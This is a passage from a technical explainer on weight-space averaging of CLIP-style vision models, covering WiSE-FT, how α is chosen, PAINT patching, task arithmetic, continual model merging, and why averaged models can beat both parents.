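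Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy followed by average accuracy under the five shifts.

| Model | Zero-shot | End-to-end fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

In every row, averaging at α = 0.5 improves on the fine-tuned model under shift, by 2.3 to 7.1 points. The averaged CLIP model beats both its zero-shot and fine-tuned versions on everything, but ALIGN, the JFT model and BASIC-L do not match that result at this α. ALIGN loses 1.9 points on ImageNet and the JFT model loses 2.5. BASIC-L gains on ImageNet but stays 0.7 points below its zero-shot version under shift.

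Other values of α do better. For the JFT model, Wortsman and colleagues highlight α = 0.8, which gives 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.0% under shift. Compared with the fine-tuned model, that is 0.2 points lower on ImageNet and 2.2 points higher under shift. For BASIC-L, α = 0.2 matches the fine-tuned model's 87.5% on ImageNet and reaches 85.0% under shift, higher than the zero-shot model. Some value of α worked well for every model tested, but it was not always near 0.5.

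Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average accuracy under shift, but raised ALIGN's by 0.4 points and the JFT model's by 4.5. Averaging at α = 0.5 added another 3.4 and 2.3 points, respectively, so it can help even when fine-tuning has not reduced accuracy under shift.

### Training settings

Learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy under distribution shift differed by up to 8 points. Someone with only ImageNet data would have had no good reason to prefer one over the other. Over a wider range, choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy makes the model less robust. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8.

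Averaging removed most of this sensitivity. Even at 3 × 10⁻⁵, where plain fine-tuning gives a fragile model, moving α away from 1 recovered the accuracy under shift without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. The averaged models were as good as or better than any the team could get by changing the other settings, so one training run and a search over α can replace a search over many runs. The pattern was similar with stronger augmentation (random crops, flips and changes of colour). However, averaging failed outright for some of the nine CLIP models that Abdollahpoorrostam later tested.

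### Simpler ways to stay close to the zero-shot model

Wortsman and colleagues tried more direct ways to keep the weights of ViT-B/16 close to θ₀. They used a lower learning rate, fewer epochs, early stopping, or a penalty λ·‖θ − θ₀‖² in the training loss, which grows as the weights move away from their starting values. When they plotted ImageNet accuracy against accuracy under shift, none of these methods reached the curve traced by varying α. This is evidence that averaging does more than reduce the amount of fine-tuning.

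One alternative did reach the curve, an exponential moving average. This is a running average of the weights that the computer updates after each training step t:

μ_t = γ·μ_{t−1} + (1 − γ)·θ_t

The decay γ is slightly below 1 and controls how slowly old weights fade. If the running average starts from the zero-shot weights, so that μ₀ = θ₀, then after T steps

μ_T = γᵀ·θ₀ + (1 − γᵀ)·θ̄

where γᵀ means γ to the power T, and θ̄ is a weighted average of the weights visited during fine-tuning. This is weight interpolation with α = 1 − γᵀ, except that θ̄ takes the place of the final weights. With 512 images per step, ten epochs on ImageNet come to about 25,000 steps. A decay of 0.99999 then corresponds to α ≈ 0.22, and a decay of 0.9999 to α ≈ 0.92.

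As the formula shows, this kind of moving average includes a share of the zero-shot weights, so it is unsurprising that it traces the same curve. The team also tried a version without that share, which still improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the distribution shifts. Averaging the result with the zero-shot model could improve robustness further. A moving average is therefore more a related method to WiSE-FT than a competing one. Its main drawback is that one has to choose γ before training, whereas one can choose α afterwards.

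The comparison with distillation covers only last-layer fine-tuning. Distillation here trains the classifier both to predict the correct labels and to reproduce the zero-shot model's outputs. A setting between 0 and 1 balances the two goals, much as α balances the two models, but each value needs its own training run. WiSE-FT did as well as or better than distillation, which usually did slightly better than penalising distance from the zero-shot classifier. Averaging the two models' probabilities after the softmax performed about the same as averaging their weights.

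With end-to-end fine-tuning, an output ensemble gave a similarly favourable trade-off but needed twice the computation. Wortsman and colleagues also combined the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of EfficientNet-B6, an ImageNet model of a different design that others had trained separately. Using equal shares of the two models' outputs raised accuracy under shift from the EfficientNet's 62.3% to 75.9% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.5% to 86.2%. CLIP can therefore make an unrelated model more robust. When the two models share a starting point, they can be combined in a single network.

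Later papers still use the original results as a baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), for instance, takes its WiSE-FT figures for ViT-B/16 from Wortsman and colleagues, and those figures match the α = 0.5 results. Comparisons of this kind measure a new method against an average whose mixing coefficient, α, was not tuned.

### Choosing α

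Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when one knows nothing specific about the data the model will be used on, because it is simple and came close to the best result in most of their experiments. In an appendix, they report the gap for the two CLIP models. The best α beats 0.5 by 0 to 0.4 points on the average of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. The gap can be larger on individual test sets. For ViT-B/16 fine-tuned end to end, it is 0.9 points on ImageNet and 2.4 on ImageNet-A.

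Their full tables show why 0.5 works as a compromise. They evaluated 21 values of α, in steps of 0.05, for six models fine-tuned end to end. These are the values that gave the highest scores:

| Model | Best α for ImageNet | Best α for the average of the shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.40 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 0.60–0.70 | 0.35 |
| ALIGN | 0.90–0.95 | 0.45–0.55 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 0.90–1.00 | 0.60–0.70 |
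| BASIC-M | 0.75–1.00 | 0.45 |
| BASIC-L | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.20 |

For all six, the α that works best for ImageNet is higher than the α that works best for the shifts. This matters because users usually have only reference data. Someone who tuned α for ViT-B/16 by ImageNet accuracy would pick about 0.7. That model scores 60.6% under shift, 2.4 points less than with α = 0.5, which needs no tuning, and it does worse than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A. Tuning the learning rate on reference data causes a more severe form of the same problem.

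Wortsman and colleagues chose the "best α" separately for each test set, and again for the average, to get the highest score on each, so the "best α" results do not all come from one model. For ViT-L/14@336px, the 87.1% on ImageNet requires an α of at least 0.60 and the 90.3% on ImageNet-R requires an α of at most 0.30, so no single α gives both. The paper's headline gains of 0.8 to 3.3 points on the seven target datasets also use the best α for each dataset. With α fixed at 0.5, the gains are 0.6 to 2.8 points.

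Picking the highest of 21 scores on a test set inflates the result by chance, though probably only slightly here, because accuracy changes smoothly with α and the test sets hold thousands of images. A more serious problem is that the choice uses labels from the shifted data. A user who had such labels could tune on them or add them to the training set, and the shift would no longer be unforeseen. An α chosen for one shift also may not suit another. For ViT-B/16, the best values for ImageNet-R are 0.20 to 0.30, which give at most 70.6% on ImageNetV2, slightly less than plain fine-tuning.

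The α = 0.5 results are much closer to what a user would get, although the recommendation to use 0.5 is also based on the test sets for which the paper reports results. For the JFT model, the paper highlights α = 0.8 but gives no rule that would have led a user to choose it in advance.

Choosing α on test data has since become common enough that some authors defend it. Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, fine-tuned SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, to find clothes that match a written description. They tried ten values of α on their evaluation benchmarks and kept 0.4, which had the largest minimum margin over the competing models. They call this standard practice for WiSE-FT and argue that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. They add that any value from 0.3 to 0.6 would have beaten every competitor. A range that wide is reasonable evidence that 0.4 was not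 just a lucky choice, but they found it on the same benchmarks. On one of them, Fashion200k, the model leads its closest competitor by only 0.286 to 0.283, so results on a fresh test set would be more convincing.

How well the default of 0.5 works also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) applied averaging to CLIP models fine-tuned with its own method and found that middle values of α were not near the best. The paper suggests this may be because its method moves the weights out of the low-loss region that ordinary fine-tuning stays in.

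Some later methods try to set α automatically. *Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling* adjusts it while the model is in use. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) merges two checkpoints from continual learning, using a separate coefficient for each tensor (block of weights). Each coefficient starts at 0.5 and is then fitted on a small dataset.

Wortsman and colleagues left open which α is best for a given target, and they listed object detection and language as areas for future work. They had no explanation for how error on the reference data relates to error on shifted data along the line between the two models. They also warned that because the averaged model keeps much of the zero-shot model, it may keep that model's biases and potential for misuse, such as in surveillance.

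## Patching: adding tasks to a model without forgetting others

Patching is meant to improve a model's accuracy on one task, called the patching task, without reducing its accuracy on others, called supported tasks. For example, a model that is bad at reading house numbers but good at naming animals and everyday objects might be patched to read the numbers better while still naming the animals and objects as well as before. These two tasks have no classes in common, whereas WiSE-FT deals with a single task under changing conditions, such as recognising the same ImageNet classes in sketches after fine-tuning on photographs.

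In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) introduced PAINT (patching with interpolation), which applies the weighted average from WiSE-FT to this problem. They took the word "patching" from software development, where a patch fixes one fault without a rewrite. Rewriting a model would mean adding the new task's data to the pre-training data and training again from scratch. They estimate that pre-training ViT-L/14 takes about 10,000 times as much computation as patching it.

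### The procedure

PAINT fine-tunes the zero-shot model on the patching task and then averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as WiSE-FT does. The main technical difference is the classification layer W. Both methods start with the W that CLIP's text encoder produces from the class names, but WiSE-FT trains it further, while PAINT keeps it frozen and fine-tunes only the image encoder.

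Freezing W keeps the model usable for any list of classes. A model with its own trained W for house numbers can output only digits. With W frozen, the image encoder has to learn to place a picture of a seven near the text encoder's existing vector for the caption. Pictures and captions still share one space, so a user can classify images for a new task by writing captions for it. Ilharco and colleagues found that freezing W had a negligible effect on accuracy on the three datasets they checked.

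The patching method uses the α with the highest average of two accuracies, one on held-out images from the patching task and one on held-out images from a supported task, usually ImageNet. Unlike the "best α" results for WiSE-FT, this choice doesn't use test data, but it does require labelled images from a supported task. The rule doesn't limit how much the model may forget, since a gain of 10 points on the patching task outweighs a loss of 9 on the supported one. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the loss is small.

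### Results on single tasks

The patching tasks were nine datasets chosen because a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features beat zero-shot CLIP on them by more than 10 points. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain images taken from above. The others are Stanford Cars, Describable Textures, SUN397 (scenes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and KITTI, where the model judges how far away a vehicle is. The supported tasks were five datasets with a smaller gap: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 and STL-10.

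Patching ViT-L/14 separately for each of the nine tasks raised accuracy on the patching task by 15 to 60 points and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point. The table shows the results for SVHN, with accuracy in per cent. Of the three vision transformers tested, ViT-B/32 takes the least compute to run and ViT-L/14 takes the most.

| Model and test set | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
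|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, SVHN | 31.5 | 78.3 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 63.4 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 47.2 |
| ViT-L/14, SVHN | 58.6 | 88.7 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 75.5 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 73.0 |

As α increases from 0 (the zero-shot weights) to 1 (the fine-tuned weights), most of the gain on SVHN comes before α = 0.5 and most of the loss on ImageNet comes after it. Moving ViT-B/32 back from α = 1 to α = 0.5 lowers its SVHN accuracy by 2 points and raises its ImageNet accuracy by more than 13. Its ImageNet accuracy is still 2.9 points below the original, so the claim that patching loses less than a point holds for ViT-L/14 but not for every model.

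Early stopping, a lower learning rate and a penalty on distance from the starting weights offer similar compromises between the two tasks. Interpolation could match these methods. This is a weaker result than for robust fine-tuning, where Wortsman and colleagues found that the same methods fell short of the curve produced by varying α. In patching, the main advantage of interpolation is that it requires fewer training runs.

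Some methods from continual learning, which studies how to train on one task after another, beat PAINT on some tasks. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier data. On an open reproduction of CLIP, it did slightly better than PAINT on MNIST and EuroSAT but worse on SUN397. It also needs the pre-training data, which isn't public for OpenAI's models. Learning without forgetting, which trains the model to keep reproducing its old outputs, did no better than PAINT, though averaging the resulting weights with the original ones improved it.

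Patching can work on a model that has no text encoder and no initial skill at the new task. Ilharco and colleagues took vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, added ten outputs for the digits with all their weights set to zero, and fine-tuned on MNIST. Interpolation then gave over 99% accuracy on MNIST and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

A more serious concern is that ImageNet may not represent everything else the model can do. Averaged over the nine tasks, choosing α with a different supported task made little difference, but the paper's full tables contain exceptions. For ViT-L/14 patched on traffic signs, α = 0.6 is about the best value by the ImageNet criterion. It lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points on ImageNet but by 8.6 points on CIFAR-100, from 78.3% to 69.7%. At α = 0.4, the loss on CIFAR-100 is only 2.5 points, and the model is still 97.0% accurate on the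 signs, compared with 98.9%. Anyone who depends on a particular ability therefore has reason to include it in the validation data.

### Why larger models are easier to patch

To compare models of different sizes, the team needed a measure of how much one loses by making a single model do both jobs. Write S(α) for accuracy on the supported task and P(α) for accuracy on the patching task. The accuracy distance to optimal is

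½·[max_α S(α) + max_α P(α)] − ½·max_α [S(α) + P(α)]

The first term is the average accuracy when each task uses its own best α, which would take two separate models, and the second is the best average accuracy when both tasks share one α. Suppose a model scores 80% on the supported task and 40% on the patching task at α = 0, 78% and 88% at α = 0.5, and 60% and 90% at α = 1. Two separate models would average (80 + 90)/2 = 85%. The best single model, at α = 0.5, averages (78 + 88)/2 = 83%, so the distance is 2 points. A distance of zero would mean that a single α was best for both tasks.

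This distance shrinks as models grow. For SVHN and ImageNet, it is about 2.5 points for ViT-B/32 and 0.5 for ViT-L/14, based on the paper's accuracies. Ilharco and colleagues connect this to how much fine-tuning changes a model. In larger models, the weights before and after fine-tuning point in more similar directions, and so do the two versions' representations of images. A model that needs to change less to learn a task forgets less of what it could already do. This explanation fits the measurements, but the evidence is a correlation across a few models.

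Fine-tuning alone also does less harm to a large model, so averaging improves it less. With one α shared by all nine tasks, the best average of patching and ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/32 is 74.0%, about 4 points above plain fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14 it is 83.8%, only about half a point above. The small model still ends up further from the ideal, despite its larger gain.

The team also patched four of CLIP's ResNets and got weaker results than with vision transformers of similar size, although larger ResNets again did better than smaller ones. They note that other researchers had found ResNets more prone to catastrophic forgetting.

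### Adding several tasks

There are three ways to patch a model for k tasks. Joint patching pools all the training data, fine-tunes once on the mixture, and interpolates once with the same formula as for a single task.

Sequential patching handles tasks one at a time and uses each patched model as the starting point for the next. If θ_{i−1} is the model after i − 1 patches and φ_i is the result of fine-tuning it on task i, then

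θ_i = (1 − α_i)·θ_{i−1} + α_i·φ_i = θ_{i−1} + α_i·(φ_i − θ_{i−1})

Each step adds a scaled change to the model's current weights. The formula does not remove earlier changes, but a later one can still interfere with them.

Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy of the zero-shot model on each task and then combines all the copies:

θ = (1 − α₁ − … − α_k)·θ₀ + α₁·θ₁ + … + α_k·θ_k

where θ_i is now the copy fine-tuned on task i. Trying 21 values for each of nine coefficients would mean almost 800 billion combinations, so the team used a single α and interpolated between θ₀ and the plain average of the nine fine-tuned models. An automatic search over separate coefficients improved accuracy by less than half a point.

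The table compares the three methods on all nine tasks. Combined accuracy is the mean of ImageNet accuracy and the average accuracy on the patching tasks. The sequential figures are averages over three task orders, and the last column uses a separate model for each task.

| Model | Unpatched | Parallel | Sequential | Joint | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
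| ViT-B/16 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 68.0 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Joint patching works best, as expected, since it is the only method that uses all the data at once. Ilharco and colleagues report that the jointly patched ViT-L/14 comes within 0.5 points of ten separate models (the rounded averages in the table differ by 0.6). A jointly patched ViT-B/32 beats an unpatched ViT-L/14 by 6.1 points, although the larger model needs 12 times as much computation per image.

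The sequential results are the most informative about forgetting, because damage can build up from one task to the next. Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on the nine tasks in turn, with no averaging, left its combined accuracy 4.6 points below that of the unpatched model. Averaging after each task instead raised it by 11 points. Even with averaging, ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy dropped from 63.4% to about 55%, while ViT-L/14 lost only about 2 points. Patched models also fell further behind separate models with each added task.

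Parallel patching has the lowest combined accuracy at every size, but it protects ImageNet accuracy better than sequential patching does. ViT-B/32 keeps 60.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Parallel patching is weak on the new tasks. On KITTI, ViT-L/14 reaches only 49.6% with parallel patching, compared with 85.1% with joint patching. One possible reason is that the formula uses a single α for nine models. Each model is weighted by α/9, so the average contains at most a ninth of the change that any one task needed.

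Using a separate coefficient for each task can help when there are few tasks. For MNIST and EuroSAT together, a grid search with ViT-L/14 found coefficients that averaged 90.9% over the two tasks and ImageNet, compared with 86.9% for a shared α.

### Improvement on classes the model never trained on

A patched model can still classify with any captions, so researchers can test it on classes absent from the patch. Ilharco and colleagues split each of the nine datasets into two halves with different classes, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose every time, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. It rose from 79.9% to 87.2% on EuroSAT and from 72.8% to 88.9% on SVHN.

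They then patched on one dataset and tested on another, using four related pairs in both directions.

| Patched on | Tested on | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 58.6 | 68.9 | +10.3 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 76.4 | 93.2 | +16.8 |
| EuroSAT | RESISC45 | 71.0 | 69.7 | −1.3 |
| RESISC45 | EuroSAT | 60.2 | 70.4 | +10.2 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 67.7 | 70.8 | +3.1 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 76.4 | 77.5 | +1.1 |
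| GTSRB | MTSD | 19.3 | 30.8 | +11.5 |
| MTSD | GTSRB | 50.6 | 69.8 | +19.2 |

MTSD is another set of traffic signs, and FashionMNIST has small pictures of clothes that resemble MNIST only in their visual style. Accuracy fell in one case, when the model was patched on EuroSAT and tested on RESISC45. EuroSAT has 10 classes and RESISC45 has 45, so patching on EuroSAT may make the model worse at telling some of the RESISC45 classes apart. The paper doesn't test this explanation or give a general account of when transfer will happen.

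Three case studies targeted known weaknesses of CLIP. The first concerned misleading text. CLIP may classify a picture of a cat as a dog if the cat has a note on it with the word "dog". The team digitally added wrong class names to SUN397 images, patched the model on them, and tested it on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes. Accuracy on the photographs rose by 41 points for ViT-L/14, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. None of the photographed objects or written words was a SUN397 class. The model only had to choose between the object and the word on the note, which made the test easier. Larger models were more easily misled before patching, but patching also helped them more.

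The second case was counting. Patching the model on computer-generated scenes with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects raised its accuracy on scenes with 3, 7 or 10 objects from 59% to over 99%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. This is good evidence that the patch transfers to unseen numbers, but weaker evidence that the model can count in general, because it chose among only three widely spaced answers.

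The third was visual question answering, where the model picks one of 18 answers to a question about a picture. The team turned each question and possible answer into a caption, which made the problem ordinary classification. Patching raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the task by 18 points and again lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. In the test, 87% of the captions had not appeared in training.

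### From patching to task arithmetic

In terms of the task vector τ = θ₁ − θ₀, a single-task patch is θ₀ + α·τ. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, started from this form and dropped the requirement that the result lie between two trained models. To add several tasks, they compute

θ = θ₀ + λ·(τ₁ + … + τ_k)

and choose the scale λ on held-out data. This closely resembles parallel patching. With one shared α, parallel patching adds the same sum of task vectors multiplied by α/k, so for eight tasks the multiplier can't exceed 1/8. Task arithmetic allows larger values, which reduces the dilution but can take the weights outside the region between the trained models.

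The team divided the combined model's accuracy on each task by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone, so that they could average over tasks of different difficulty. For pairs drawn from eight of PAINT's nine patching tasks (all but KITTI), the combined CLIP models kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average. With all eight tasks, the best model kept 91.2%. These averages cover only the added tasks, so they don't show how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks.

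Subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at the task. For ViT-L/14, this lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The method can therefore remove an unwanted ability, such as reading personal information in pictures. Task vectors can also be combined by analogy. For instance, adding the vectors for sketches of dogs and photographs of lions, then subtracting the vector for photographs of dogs, should help with sketches of lions. In tests of this kind, accuracy on the missing combination rose by 3.4 points on average, about as much as from labelling a hundred examples.

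Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other and suggested that this limits interference when the vectors are added. The largest overlaps were between related tasks, such as the two datasets of digits. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), a later theoretical paper, identifies a different necessary condition, weight disentanglement, under which each direction in the weights affects only its own task.

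### Merging models as they arrive

Recent work on vision models combines the parallel and sequential settings in continual merging. Different people may fine-tune copies of the same original model, and the copies arrive one at a time. The merging program keeps only the original, the current merged model and the newest copy, so its memory needs don't grow with the number of tasks. The simplest method adds λ times each new task vector to the merged model. *MINGLE* (2025) notes that this takes little computation but is sensitive to λ, and that dissimilar tasks can interfere destructively. Task vectors can evidently interfere even when they are nearly at right angles.

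*Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called OPCM to reduce both problems. Before adding a new task vector, OPCM removes the parts that overlap with the main directions in which the merged model has already changed. It then rescales the total to keep the merged model at a roughly constant distance from the original. If t task vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their sum is √t times as long as one of them, so the method has to divide by √t. The scaling factors it computed were close to √t. With 20 tasks, each gets a weight of about 0.22, compared with 0.05 in a plain average.

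They merged CLIP models in ten random orders. The table shows average percentage accuracy on the merged tasks. Repeated fine-tuning means training one model on each dataset in turn, without merging.

| Model and number of tasks | Original | Simple addition | OPCM | Repeated fine-tuning | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 8 | 48.1 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 79.8 | 90.4 |
| ViT-B/32, 20 | 55.6 | 60.6 | 65.7 | 62.6 | 89.8 |
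| ViT-L/14, 8 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14, 20 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 93.5 |

OPCM beats simple addition in every row, by about 5 to 8 points. Plain repeated fine-tuning beats OPCM with eight tasks, and also with 20 tasks for the larger model, but it needs access to a shared model and each dataset in turn, which continual merging is designed to avoid. With 20 tasks, every merged model scores far below the separate models.

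Larger models also forget less. On eight tasks, a merged ViT-L/14 lost an average of 2.6 points on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence, while ViT-B/32 lost 6.3. On 20 tasks, the losses were much closer, at 6.5 and 7.8 points. This measure can make a weak method look better than it is, because a model that learns little from a task has little accuracy to lose on it. On 20 tasks, models merged by simple addition forgot less than those merged with OPCM at both sizes, but they were also less accurate.

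Results of this kind don't measure accuracy on supported tasks such as ImageNet, which PAINT set out to protect. *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging* (2026), for example, scores the merged model after each step only on the tasks it has received so far. This may partly explain why repeated fine-tuning looks so much better here than in the PAINT experiments, where ImageNet made up half of the combined accuracy, though the training settings also differed. *SAFE-Merge* (2026) explicitly aims to preserve general knowledge while merging sequences of 8, 14 and 20 vision datasets.

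Averaging has also helped when pre-training continues on newer data. According to the survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026), an early method that merged successive CLIP models, with coefficients tuned to protect older tasks, brought limited gains compared with replaying old data. Later methods did better by keeping a moving average of the weights. They added new knowledge while maintaining or improving zero-shot accuracy, especially over shorter periods of training, and worked well across model sizes.

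## Why an averaged model can beat both of its parents

On ImageNet and each of its five shifted versions, some average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models classified more images correctly than either parent. Researchers have offered several partly overlapping explanations, some with much better evidence than others.

### Complementary errors

The simplest explanation is that the parents make different mistakes and the averaged model tends to keep the better answer. Wortsman and colleagues examined this for last-layer fine-tuning, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs.

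Suppose the zero-shot model scores class A above class B by a margin m₀, and the fine-tuned model scores B above A by m₁. Between these two classes, the average picks A when

(1 − α)·m₀ > α·m₁

When the parents disagree at α = 0.5, the parent with the larger margin determines the averaged model's prediction. Averaging should therefore help if the parents often disagree, one of them is right, and the right one usually has the larger margin.

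The team first measured how often the two models disagree and one of them is right. This was common on both the reference and the shifted data, even though the models share an image encoder. By contrast, two last-layer classifiers fine-tuned on the same data end up nearly identical.

They then checked which parent's label the averaged model more often matches at α = 0.5 when the parents disagree. It is the fine-tuned model's on ImageNet and the zero-shot model's on four of the five shifts. The exception is ImageNetV2, which was built to resemble ImageNet. The fine-tuned model also has the larger average margin on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model has the larger one under shift. A single fixed α can therefore favour different parents on different kinds of data.

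This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The counts include cases where the averaged model gives a wrong label, and a margin that is larger on average may not be larger on the images where a parent is right. The mechanism also doesn't guarantee a gain in every case. At α = 0.5, the last-layer average was less accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model.

### Right answers from two wrong parents

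When there are more than two classes, an averaged model can also pick a label that neither parent chose. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) took CLIP, a version of it fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the average of the two, and sorted test images into eight groups by which of the three models were right. Under distribution shift, the average correctly classified many images that both parents got wrong. They call this the FalseFalseTrue phenomenon.

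Some of these successes could be luck, because averaging the weights of a non-linear network also disturbs its predictions haphazardly. To estimate how many, the team counted the images that both parents classified correctly but the averaged model got wrong, an error that an output ensemble never makes. These were about 0.5% of the images in every test set. After subtracting this share, the team still found a substantial number of corrected images on every shifted test set.

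On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the corrected images outnumber the average's lead over its better parent. The average must therefore have done worse than that parent on images that only one parent classified correctly, so keeping the better of the parents' two answers can't explain the net gain on these test sets.

Lin and colleagues explain the phenomenon by distinguishing two kinds of features. An invariant feature predicts the label everywhere, while a spurious feature predicts it in the training data but may fail elsewhere. For a model that has to tell dogs, cows and camels apart, shape is invariant, while background and fur are spurious. In the training pictures, the dogs are black and stand on a floor, the cows are dotted and stand on grass, and the camels are brown and stand on sand.

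One parent uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass and give these scores:

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass misleads the first parent and the brown fur misleads the second. Because both give the dog 0.4 for its shape, averaging keeps that score but halves the two misleading ones. At a given α, the scores are 0.4, 0.6(1 − α) and 0.6α, so the averaged model is right when α is between 1/3 and 2/3. If both parents had relied on the background, they would have made the same mistake and averaging would not have helped.

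The team also made heat maps of the image regions that influence CLIP's predictions. The two parents relied on different features, and the averaged model relied on a wider range of them. The maps illustrate this explanation but don't show how often it accounts for a corrected prediction.

### A voting model of distribution shift

To calculate how much diversity helps, Lin and colleagues set up a simplified problem with three classes. In the training data, every feature points to the correct class. Under shift, the invariant features still do, but each spurious feature keeps its link to the correct class only with probability 1 − p. With probability p, it points to a class drawn at random from all three, so it points to each of the two wrong classes with probability p/3. A larger p means a stronger shift. The draw is made once for each class, not for each picture, so if one dog moves from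 the floor to the grass, all the dogs do.

A model selects some of the features and fits a linear classifier to them. If the features are at right angles and there is little noise, a class's score is the number of selected features that indicate it, so classification works like a vote.

Suppose each parent uses two invariant and three spurious features, and the parents share none. The correct class always gets two votes. A parent fails outright if all three spurious features vote for the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If two vote for one wrong class and the third votes for the other, the correct class is tied for first place and wins half the time. This has probability 6(p/3)³. The parent's expected accuracy is

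1 − 2(p/3)³ − ½·6(p/3)³ = 1 − 5p³/27

(The main text of the paper prints 1 − p³/9, but its proof and simulations agree with 5p³/27.)

The average has four invariant and six spurious features. To outvote the correct class, at least five of the six spurious features must point to the same wrong class. Including ties, the expected accuracy is

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

At p = 0.9, each parent is right 86.5% of the time, and the averaged model is right 97.3% of the time. Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs here because the parents share no features.

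For a model with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, the general result is

accuracy = F_p( [(1 − p)·n_s + n_v] / √n_s )

where F_p is an increasing function. The numerator is the correct class's expected lead over a wrong one, and the denominator reflects how much the spurious votes scatter. Combining two equally good parents with no shared features doubles the lead but multiplies the scatter by only √2. The quantity inside F_p therefore grows by a factor of √2, and accuracy rises.

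If one parent is much weaker, averaging can produce a worse model than the stronger parent alone. In the paper's example, this can happen when the stronger parent has 5 invariant and 20 spurious features and the weaker parent has no invariant features.

Much earlier work on distribution shift tried to make models ignore spurious features. This analysis suggests that using many different ones can be a good alternative, provided they fail independently. If they all mislead the models in the same direction, the averaged model fails too. The formula gives expected accuracy over many possible shifts but does not guarantee the accuracy on any one of them.

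### A test with coloured patches

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues created MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 32 coloured patches each. In training, the colour of every patch indicates the digit. At test time, each patch loses this link with probability p. In a control dataset, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches in an image have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature.

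They trained small two-layer networks from different random weights and combined their outputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | p | One network | Two networks | Sixteen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.7 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.8 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.9 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.8 | 27.9 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

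The ensemble improved as it grew when there were many spurious features, but with only one spurious feature, sixteen networks did no better than a single network. The team also blacked out individual patches to see which ones affected the predictions. Each network relied on its own subset of patches, and the ensemble used more of them than a single network did.

The control makes this good evidence that diverse features can explain an ensemble's gain. But the experiment tested only output ensembles. The team didn't test averaged weights because it had no suitable pre-trained model for the dataset, and networks trained from separate random weights usually can't be averaged. The patches were also designed to be independent, while real backgrounds, textures and colours may not be.

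### Why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs

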